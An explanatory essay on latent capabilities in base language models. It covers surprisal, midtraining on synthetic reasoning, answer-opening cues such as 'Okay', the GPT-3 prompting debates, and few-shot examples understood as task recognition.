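# Latent capability in base language models and the prompter's share of the intelligence

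## Base models, prompts and the two questions

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text will come next. Developers make one by running a neural network over a very large body of text, often trillions of words, and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make its estimates more accurate. A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or earn rewards. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models and then go through that further training, called post-training.

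The same base model, with unchanged weights, may fail most of a set of mathematics problems when someone simply types them in, then solve most of them after a change of wording, a few worked examples, or a rule for choosing among several answers. A latent capability is a competence that a model shows under some conditions but not in response to an ordinary request. The prompter is whoever supplies the task, the wording and the examples and chooses among the outputs, usually a person but sometimes another program. When a model succeeds under the right conditions, it is unclear how much of the success was already in the model and how much should be credited to the prompter.

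### Predicting the next token

Base models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. It splits the numeral 1234567 into the three tokens 1, 234 and 567, which keeps the tokens aligned with place value (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). Earlier research had found that this helps with arithmetic.

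At each step the model takes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works through a familiar sentence. After "The quick brown fox", training should push up the probability of "jumps"; after "The quick brown fox jumps", that of "over"; and so on to the end. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

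P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁ is the first token and the vertical bar means "given". Such products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 spread its probability evenly, each token would get 1/32,000, and a nine-token sentence would get about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. So developers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and training minimizes the negative of that sum across the whole body of text.

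With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity is called surprisal: minus the base-2 logarithm of an event's probability, measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. A token from the vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens has about 15 bits. The surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its successive tokens, and a model that predicts text well gives real text a low surprisal.

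To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling. Two runs from the same starting text can differ, so a model that answers a question wrongly in one run can answer it correctly in the next.

The prompt is the text present before sampling begins. It doesn't change the weights, only what comes after the bar in the formula, yet that can change nearly everything about the output. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defines prompting broadly, as interacting with a language model in natural language and observing its behaviour, either in the text it produces or in the probabilities themselves. The paper distinguishes prompt engineering from prompt science. Prompt engineering looks for the wording that scores best on one task with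 one model, which reveals little about what the model can do. Prompt science reveals more by varying the wording to test a general claim, for instance that adding "let's think step by step" raises scores in mathematics.

### Why a question may get more questions

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) uses the following problem as an illustration. At a school, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of all the students. How many students attend the school? The answer is 834 × 3/2, or 1,251.

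In ordinary text, a sentence like that often appears on a worksheet, with another problem underneath and the answers on a different page. A program that only predicts worksheets should therefore continue with problem 2, which may be an excellent prediction even though it doesn't answer the first problem. Patel lists this behavior among the standard complaints about base models, which may respond to a question with more questions because their training data contain lists of questions.

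A prompter can make a base model more likely to start solving a problem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model gives a probability of 1/8 to continuations that start on a solution, a surprisal of 3 bits. The prompter then types "Solution:" under the problem, and the probability rises to 1/2, a surprisal of 1 bit. The added word contains no arithmetic, but it makes a solution 2 bits less surprising.

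In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often base models try to answer a question rather than just continue the text. They gave several models 500 mathematics questions with no added text and had another model judge the responses. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion weights, tried to answer least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried more often when given the question in a suitable template, a few lines that present it as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time without a template.

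A response that never attempts the question is weak evidence about competence. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, gives base models a few examples first because a bare question would mix up missing knowledge with a failure to understand the format. But a response in the wrong format doesn't always hide competence. *It's All Training* (2026) reports on two small models of 600 million weights, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents from the web. Neither produced valid multiple-choice answers before post-training. Afterward both did, but they scored at chance (24.0% and 25.6%) on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects with four options per question, so their earlier format failures had hidden very little competence.

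### What post-training changes

In the simplest kind of post-training, developers collect questions followed by good answers and keep training the model to predict the next token on this text. Patel points out that the model still completes text, but is now much more likely to complete a question with an answer. Developers usually add special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin, so that the model can distinguish a request from a stray phrase.

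The other main kind is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a problem, and a program or a person scores them. Training then raises the probability of whatever led to high scores. In mathematics and coding, a program can score answers by checking the final result or running the code. The long reasoning that some models write out before they answer comes mostly from some mixture of the two methods.

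The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished models, which makes it easier to study each training stage separately. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three models built on one base model. Think reasons at length before answering, and Instruct replies directly. The third, RL-Zero, is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without first training on example answers, so comparing it with the base model isolates the effect of rewards.

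Among other effects, post-training makes certain openings more probable. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-weight base model and tracked the probability of an opening that tends to lead into careful reasoning. It rose from 0.14 to 0.65, so the opening's surprisal fell from about 2.8 bits to 0.6. They suggest distinguishing a model's abilities from its habits, since training can change how often a behaviour appears without adding new behaviours. Researchers disagree about how much of post-training is a change of habit in this sense, and the answer probably differs from model to model.

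### "Base" no longer means raw web text

Developers now commonly insert a stage between the main pretraining and post-training, so many base models of 2025 and 2026 can no longer be described as just a compressed internet. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term midtraining has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between the two, typically with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions.

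The contents of Olmo 3's training data are public. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining adds another 100 billion. Synthetic "thinking" text, in which other models reason their way through problems, makes up about 8.3% of the midtraining mix, and instructions with responses make up another 6.1%. Ettinger and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, write some of the reasoning. The thinking text is only about 8.3 billion tokens, roughly one in seven hundred of those the base model trained on, but it comes near the end of training. In a test on an earlier version of the mix, adding the thinking and instruction text raised the base model's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and its other scores rose by less. Both kinds of text were added at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

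Other developers have done the same. *K2-V2* (2025) reports a midtraining set with more than 250 million mathematical problems, whose solutions and reasoning came from openly available models. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) moved reasoning data into pretraining. They trained 8-billion-weight models from scratch on a trillion tokens, with reasoning data as a fifth of the mix, and the best of them gained 28.4% in mathematics over a model trained without any. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers spread reasoning examples through pretraining from an early stage. *It's All Training* used its small web-text models as a comparison for a model pretrained entirely on synthetic text that had instruction following written into it.

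Liu and colleagues suspect a similar reason for Qwen2.5's readiness to answer. The makers of the mathematical version used question-and-answer data from a chat model during pretraining, and Liu and colleagues guess that the makers joined the questions and answers into continuous text. If so, a bare question resembles the first half of a kind of document the model was trained on.

Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." For researchers who want a cleaner base model, the company released TrueBase, an early version of its model trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. Even TrueBase's training data was some way from raw web text. The full training plan was 17 trillion tokens, and the company's data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, many of them rephrasings of existing text. Only 7 trillion tokens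 came after TrueBase, so at least 1 trillion synthetic tokens must have come before it, unless much of the synthetic text went unused.

This affects how to interpret an experiment in which a base model reasons well after a small nudge. The nudge may have added nothing, but the model may have learned to reason from a stronger model's worked reasoning, seen a few billion tokens earlier in training, rather than from predicting human writing. In either case, the ability was in the weights before post-training. Showing that the base model could already reason well therefore doesn't establish how it learned to.

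### What the prompter supplies

Somebody chose the problem about the school with 834 music students and judged it worth posing. That contribution is trivial for a textbook exercise but may be most of the work for an open research question. The next input is framing. It consists of the request's wording, its layout, and sometimes the first few words of the answer, which the model then continues. Wang and colleagues found that starting the answer with two fixed tokens can be enough for a base model to match its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning.

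The prompter may also put examples before the problem, such as two other fraction questions with their solutions. Examples show the format but may also give information about the method, which makes them harder to classify than a bare "Solution:". Finally, the prompter may use selection, for example by drawing ten answers and keeping one, chosen by judgement or an automatic check. Selection adds no words to the prompt, so a reader who sees only the finished output cannot detect it.

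The prompter's share is the part of a success owed to the prompter rather than the model. Developers, the people who wrote the training text and the models that wrote synthetic reasoning also contributed, but they did so before anyone posed the problem. Their contributions went into the weights, so they count as part of the model's share.

### Ability and credit

Suppose a guest asks a hotel pianist for a Schubert sonata that the pianist has never learned. The pianist declines. The guest then produces the score, and the pianist plays the sonata well. The score didn't give the pianist the ability to play the piano, but Schubert shares the credit for the performance, and the guest perhaps deserves a little for bringing the music.

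Saying that the pianist could do it answers only one of two questions. For language models, the first is whether a competence that nobody has yet drawn out is the model's own ability. The second is how to divide credit for a success between the model and the human who set the task, framed it and picked the result.

The first question depends on the difference between competence, what a system has the underlying capacity to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Performance can fall short of competence for trivial reasons. When Ettinger and colleagues tried midtraining data that contained the special tokens for marking turns in a chat, the model's score on grade-school word problems fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had started to put those tokens into its output, and the researchers attributed the drop mainly to the scoring software no longer finding the answers. Performance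 can also make a system seem more competent than it is. Holtzman and Tan recall a finding that a model that could decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, had trouble encoding with it, so a test of decoding alone would have suggested a more general skill than the model had.

What the prompter's text contributed also matters. Elicitation brings out a competence the model already has, through prompting, sampling or light training, while teaching gives it a new one, through new information in the prompt or in training. The sonata involved some of each, since the pianist could already read and play music but had not seen these notes before. The score is easy to distinguish from the pianist's skill. In a language model, text that brings out an existing competence and text that supplies new information are both tokens in the same prompt,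 so separating them takes experiments.

The second question needs different evidence because it concerns a particular success, not a standing capacity. The answer depends on what each party contributed and how likely the result was without the prompter's contribution. Surprisal can measure some of this, but not effort or insight. A two-token opening may have few bits of surprisal and still have taken weeks to find. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, since a model might be fully able to prove a theorem and most of the credit could still go to the person who thought of asking whether it was true.

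## How framing and opening words change what a base model does

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave a limited group of outsiders access to GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. People soon began arguing over what its failures showed. Critics published questions it had answered badly. The essayist Gwern Branwen and other users reworded prompts and published good answers from the same model.

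### Nonsense questions and grape juice

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Each question followed OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary factual questions with correct answers. Every question in a document like that gets a straight answer, so another straight answer was a reasonable prediction. Lacker pointed out that the prompt contained no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt could change the results.

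Nick Cammarata of OpenAI supplied a new prompt that described an AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 now answered "yo be real" to the question about bonks. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tried a longer version with more examples on 51 questions. GPT-3 classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones correctly.

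GPT-3 mistakenly rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. After Sabeti added sensible questions about changing a tire and how a radio works, GPT-3 answered the one about the hard drive. It still rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", probably because one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. The prompt had enabled GPT-3 to reject nonsense, but some of its rejections depended on how closely a question resembled the examples.

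The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not they made sense. Davis (2022) ran a small test with a third permitted answer, "I don't know", and found that GPT-3 did object to some meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. So the model had a rough ability to spot nonsense, which Lacker's prompt had hidden completely and Cammarata's had made look better than it was.

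Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus had already been among the main critics in 2020, when they wrote *GPT-3, Bloviator* for MIT Technology Review. In one story they gave GPT-3, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis took this as evidence that GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing about the world.

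*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis's full list of tests, includes the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. When the software always took the most probable next token, the drinker ended up in the hospital all three times, which they counted as successes. GPT-3 was probably following the plot, since the blocked nose in a story like this is usually there so that the drinker won't notice a poison. The ingredient seems to have made little difference. If so, neither the three successes nor the grape juice failure is good evidence of whether GPT-3 understood what the ingredients would do.

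Marcus and Davis expected people to reword their questions, and reported one rewording that worked. When the grape juice story came with an introduction about harmless and dangerous mixtures and two possible answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. The success was also weak evidence, since a random guess would have been right half the time. Trying the same wording with bleach instead of grape juice would have been a better test.

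We can't settle the matter from the overall scores either. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses in 157 tests, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the tests to be hard and had thrown out those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled well. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 of the examples on a newer version, which succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% two years earlier. The newer version failed a sum about frogs on a log that the older one had got right. OpenAI had by then trained the model to follow instructions, so we can learn little about the effect of wording from this comparison.

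### What a failure can show

Gwern concluded from these disputes that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. Sabeti had reached the same view by asking GPT-3 for story openings with four slightly different prompts, which gave results of very different quality. Sabeti wrote in *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

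The asymmetry arises because saying that a model can do a task, in this sense, means that at least one suitable prompt gets the model to do it. A single success establishes this, but any number of failures can't rule it out, because other prompts remain untried.

A success shows that a model is competent only if luck is an unlikely explanation and the prompt didn't contain the answer. The grape juice question fails the first condition. Repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks the competence, though never proof. Suppose a competent model would succeed with one in ten of the wordings a tester might try. Ten failures in a row would then happen about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and fifty in a row about 0.5%. Real wordings resemble one another, so fifty failures are weaker evidence than fifty independent ones would be, but a long and varied search that finds nothing should still make people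 doubt that the competence is there.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), who thought that prompting usually makes models look worse than they are, raised a less obvious objection in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A model trained on human writing has to predict human mistakes as well as human knowledge, so a good predictor will often write something wrong where it could have written something right. Any score from prompting therefore reflects both how well the model guesses which task the prompt poses and how well it does the task.

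Rewording the prompt reduces the first problem but introduces another. Someone who tries many prompts, studies the failures and thinks of improvements uses a lot of knowledge about language and the task. nostalgebraist argued that the test then measures a "(human + machine) super-system". nostalgebraist conceded that if one prompt worked on every variation of a task, the model would surely be able to do it, but it would still be hard to tell which parts a machine could have done alone. One way to find out is to have a program that knows nothing about the task search for a prompt.

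### Searching for an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues came close to doing this in October 2026. They looked for cues, which are a few fixed words or symbols placed at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and one of their two main models was the base model Olmo-3-7B.

They first noticed a pattern in the model's ordinary responses. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution and ended with a reminder to put the answer after the word "Answer:", but its last sentence had no period. Most responses began by supplying the period, followed in some by a blank line and in others by a single line break. Responses with the blank line were correct 71.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for those with the single line break.

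To separate the opening from what follows it, Wang and colleagues split the probability of a response in two:

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, c is the opening and y is the rest of the response. The first factor is how likely the model is to begin in a certain way, and the second is how it goes on from there. The model's ordinary accuracy averages over all the openings it might produce, weighted by how often it produces them. Blank lines opened 29% of the responses, single line breaks 56%, and other openings, which led to correct answers 45.6% of the time, made up the remaining 15%:

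0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 ≈ 41.5

That percentage is the model's accuracy with no cue. If the blank line causes the better answers, supplying it should raise overall accuracy toward 72% with no change to the weights. But the pattern could have another cause, such as the model opening with a blank line more often on easier problems. On the 340 problems where both kinds of opening occurred, responses with the blank line were still correct 47 percentage points more often. The direct test was to set the opening in advance.

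The search for the best opening had two stages. In the first, a program looked for openings of one or two tokens that the model was already likely to produce, averaging their probabilities over 100 practice problems, and kept the top 20. In the second, it tried each of the 20 on 30 practice problems and sampled 16 responses per problem, for 9,600 responses in all. It never saw the correct answers. Instead it measured how much the 16 final answers to a problem agreed, using their entropy:

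H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum is over the distinct answers a, and p(a) is the fraction of responses that gave answer a. If all 16 responses agree, H is 0 bits. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and 16 different answers give 4 bits. The program chose the opening with the lowest average H.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". This cue reduced the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. Because a model can make the same mistake 16 times, Wang and colleagues also tested 500 openings against the correct answers. The selected cue ranked eighth, within 1.1 points of the best. A person designed the search and decided to look for agreement, but nobody used knowledge of mathematics to choose "Okay".

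### How far the cue goes

With the cue, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. RL-Zero, its reward-trained counterpart, scored 75%. The same cue worked on other tests, with 32 responses sampled for each problem. The figures are the percentages of responses that were correct:

| Test | Base model, no cue | Base model, with cue | Reward-trained model, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
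| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| AMC 23 (high-school competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

The cue matched or beat reward training on three of the five tests but fell short on the two mathematics competitions. On AIME 2024, it recovered only about half of the improvement from reward training. That test has just 30 problems, but it is where one would expect reward training to add something beyond a better start.

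The other main model, Qwen3-14B, did best with the opening "Alright,", which raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as after reward training. With this opening, it also scored slightly higher than its reward-trained counterpart on AIME 2024, at 30.0% against 26.6%. But its programming score fell from 86.3% to 82.6%, so an opening that a program selects using math problems can reduce performance on other tasks.

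On the problem about the school with 834 music students, an opening of a line break and the word "Answer" led Olmo-3-7B to write 1002 and stop. When the opening was a blank line and "Okay", it wrote several paragraphs of working and reached the correct answer, 1,251. Across 2,000 responses, phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of those that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To".

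Longer responses may account for some of the improvement from the cue, but not all of it. Responses with the cue averaged about 6,700 tokens, compared with 4,800 without it, and extra length can help by giving a model more room to write out intermediate results. However, some of the 20 candidate openings led to responses about twice as long as those with the cue, yet scored lower than using no cue. Wang and colleagues also cut off all the responses at the same number of tokens and graded what was left. At cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more, the responses with the cue were more accurate.

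Five pairs of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary gave accuracies between 27% and 42%, so merely disturbing the model's usual opening didn't help either. The effect also depended on position. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was around 70%. When they inserted it at the start of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth paragraph, with the response already well under way in one style, accuracy was between 23% and 30%, below the 38% without any insertion.

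Some models gained little or nothing from a cue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, scored 63% without a cue and only 2 points more with the one the search selected. It already wrote out solutions, so an opening could change little. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% without a cue and 2.0% with the one that worked for Olmo. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for it among those they tried. By Gwern's rule, this doesn't prove that no such cue exists, but the search had succeeded on several other models, so its failure here is some evidence that Llama had less capability to bring out.

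### Making "chicken" work

A word like "Okay" contains no information about any particular problem. Its effect most likely came from the training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in Olmo-3-7B's midtraining. To test whether such an association is enough to create a cue, Wang and colleagues changed the data and retrained the model.

They started from the version of Olmo-3-7B that existed at the end of pretraining and trained it on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens. The first was the original text. In the second they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third kept that change, and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents. The order of the documents and the other training settings stayed the same. These were the MATH-500 accuracies, in percent:

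| Opening after the blank line | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

These scores are all lower than the earlier ones, mostly because the models had only a tenth of the usual midtraining and a tighter limit on response length.

With the original data, "Chicken" led the model off topic. Asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets sold in boxes of 6, 9 or 12. After the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The word still meant a bird or food in other contexts.

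The third version of the data had the opposite effect on "Okay". After that word, the model now wrote a new question about a different equation and almost never solved the problem it had been given. It had learned from documents in which "Okay," came before questions, so it predicted a question. A base model follows one worksheet problem with another for the same reason, but here the researchers had created the behaviour on purpose.

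In the second version, "Okay" kept working even though the researchers had removed every instance from midtraining. Wang and colleagues found that it already helped before midtraining, so the model must have learned part of the association during pretraining. But the removal cut the probability that the model would write "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, a factor of 300,000. In the earlier formula, the edit almost eliminated P(c | x) but left the useful part of P(y | x, c) in place. A model can thus keep a way of working that it will almost never start on its own, and someone who only sampled from it in the ordinary way might conclude that the model had lost it.

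Accuracy with no cue also rose, from 13.8% to 23.3%, for no obvious reason. With only one training run per version of the data, differences of this size deserve some caution. The main result is much larger, and it held up in other experiments. Wang and colleagues repeated the replacement over the full 100 billion tokens of midtraining, after which accuracy was 76.9% with "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay". In another run they turned "duck" into a cue. In a different model, SmolLM3-3B, replacing "okay" with "chicken" raised accuracy with the new cue from 1.1% to 11.7% when reasoning texts made up about half a percent of the training tokens, and from 1.4% to 25.8% when they made up 10%.

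These experiments show a clear case of elicitation, in which a cue brings out mathematical competence without supplying any. Changing "okay" to "chicken" added no mathematics to the training data, and the word "chicken" in an answer gives no information about factoring. The word works because the model learned what kind of text tends to follow it. Eliciting the competence took little prompting in Olmo's case, since the model quite often produced the whole opening unaided.

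These results don't show how good the model would be at mathematics without training on synthetic reasoning texts. Wang and colleagues suggest that cues may be unusually powerful in models trained on such texts, which often begin in similar ways. A base model trained only on older web text might need a longer or more informative prompt to work in a comparable way, if it can at all.

### "Think step by step"

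The best-known phrase for improving a model's reasoning does seem to contain a useful instruction. Holtzman and Tan recount that in 2022 Wei and colleagues found that models did better in mathematics when the prompt included examples with the reasoning written out. Later that year Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added "let's think step by step". They were building on an older trick from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, whose users put "TL;DR" after a passage to get a summary. In both cases people guessed which words usually come before the kind of text they wanted. Developers then trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step, so users no longer had to ask for it.

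An irrelevant phrase can work about as well as a sensible instruction if the model has seen it used in the same contexts during training. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout Olmo-3-7B's midtraining data and trained on 10 billion tokens. With the instruction "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt and no cue in the answer, the resulting model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 17%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the original data. With "Think step by step", the accuracies were 15% and 12%.

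The experiment rules out the idea that "step by step" helps because it describes a procedure that the model follows regardless of how its training data used the words. It does not show that meaning is irrelevant. The edit put "duck duck goose" where writers had used "step by step", so the phrase had the same use in that training data. A person who grew up among people who spoke that way would also take "think duck duck goose" as a request for careful reasoning.

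Instructions that seem sensible to a person may also be less effective than an apparently empty opening. The prompts for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B already asked for step-by-step reasoning, and with that instruction but no cue the models scored 42% and 72% respectively. Wang and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having another language model revise them after seeing which answers were right. For Olmo, it produced the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67%, against 78% for the blank line and "Okay". For Qwen, it produced a 64-token paragraph about structure, principles and verification, which scored 79%, against 87% for "Alright,". They ran GEPA only once per model, and a longer search might have done better, although GEPA, unlike the search for short cues, had the correct answers to learn from.

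### Spacing, layout and scoring

If associations from training determine what a prompt does, details that mean nothing to a reader can matter as much as words. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured how sensitive models are to such details by comparing versions of the same question that differed only in formatting, like spacing and separators. According to Holtzman and Tan, findings of this kind are one reason many researchers came to distrust prompting altogether.

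Base models from 2025 and 2026 were still this sensitive. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the Olmo cue separately and found that "Okay" was almost unnecessary. A period and a blank line alone gave 76.6%, because the model nearly always wrote "Okay" next, while a period and a single line break gave 26.2%. The extra line break made a difference of 50 points, more than most changes of wording and more than reward training achieved.

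Part of such a difference can come from the scoring, as it did when stray chat tokens brought an Olmo score down to 0. The software that graded these answers also marked a response wrong if it found no final answer in certain forms. When Llama-3.1-8B was given instructions but no examples, the software found no answer in 94% of its responses, and the model's accuracy was close to zero. With four worked examples, which showed the expected layout among other things, Llama scored 18.7%. The near-zero score mostly reflected layout, but the higher score shows that correct layout alone would not have made Llama good at these problems.

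Scoring is a poor explanation for the effect of Olmo's line breaks, because they changed what the model did. After a single line break, the most common next word was "Answer", which the scoring software was looking for, yet only 14% of those responses were correct. At least one response, and perhaps a few, had nothing after the word, but most of the failures probably came from giving an answer without working it out. The next most common word was "Problem", and only 1% of the responses that began with it were correct. In one of them, the model restated the task and listed the steps needed to solve it, but never calculated anything.

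Training with rewards can leave this sensitivity in place. Wang and colleagues trained the larger Olmo-3-32B with one prompt layout. It scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with that layout, but 54.3% with another that asked for the final answer in a box. Adding a blank line and "Okay" after the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. The training had evidently made the model start well after one particular prompt, but not in general.

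The cue had much less effect on fully post-trained models. It added 1.6 points to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's score and took 0.1 from the Think version's, which was already at 96.5%. The post-trained Qwen3-14B gained 6 points from "Okay" with its reasoning mode off and nothing with it on.

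## What worked examples in the prompt supply

Worked examples usually contain information about the task, unlike a cue such as "Okay". In few-shot prompting, the prompter puts a few solved cases before a new one and lets the model continue the pattern. This became the standard way to use base models in 2020, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3's scores usually rose with the number of examples. The paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, suggests that the model learns the task from the examples.

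### Ten sentences of French

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that worked examples mainly help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned, and often don't teach it the task. Ten pairs of French and English sentences can't teach anyone much French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have known both languages already.

They tested this on French-to-English translation, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a reference version. These were the results for a version of GPT-3 that they believed had 13 billion weights:

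| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the two labels, the model did better without examples than with ten in OpenAI's format. A single example made it do worse, because the model sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

The evidence for this argument is limited. On a smaller version of GPT-3, a prompt with only the two labels scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat. A large number of examples may therefore add something that two labels don't. Translation is also the kind of task where their argument is strongest, because a prompt of that length couldn't teach a model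 a language.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two things that examples might do. In task recognition, a form of elicitation, the model works out which task it faces from the kinds of inputs and answers it sees, then applies what it learned in pretraining. It doesn't need to know which answer goes with which input. In task learning, a form of teaching, the model picks up a new rule connecting inputs to answers, so the pairing matters.

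### Weighing candidate tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task recognition a mathematical form. To predict a document well, a model has to infer what sort of document it is. The same inference can tell it which task a set of examples has in common. If the possible tasks form a list, the account becomes:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

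The sum is over the tasks. By Bayes' rule, the weight on each task, P(task | prompt), is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of the examples under that task.

Suppose a prompt pairs people with countries and ends with "Marie Curie:". The countries could be those of birth or those of death. Curie was born in Poland and died in France. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the model initially assigns probability 1/4 to birth and 3/4 to death, and that under either task it gives 0.9 to the correct country and 0.1 to the other.

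| Example added | P(birth) | P(death) | P("Poland" for Curie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Charles Darwin: England | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Albert Einstein: Germany | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| George Frideric Handel: Germany | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

Darwin was born and died in England, so that example fits both tasks equally well and doesn't change the odds. Einstein died in the United States and Handel in England, so each of those examples multiplies the odds in favor of birth by 0.9/0.1, or 9, taking them from 1:3 to 3:1 to 27:1. The surprisal of "Poland" falls from about 1.7 bits to 0.2, although the prompt doesn't include Curie's birthplace. The model already had that fact, and the prompter supplied about 1.5 bits to indicate which of two known facts to give.

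In this calculation, if the prompter's intended task starts with a probability of zero, no number of examples will raise it. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's task is among those that generated the training text. Under this and other conditions, including that the tasks produce sufficiently different text, they proved that the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows. The proof covers artificial text from a simple statistical process. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

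Researchers still disagree about whether real models behave this way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes approximate Bayesian inference as a common view of learning from examples, and cites Falck and colleagues as dissenters. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, the property means that a Bayesian learner who imagines further data drawn from its own predictions should not expect those predictions to drift in any particular direction.

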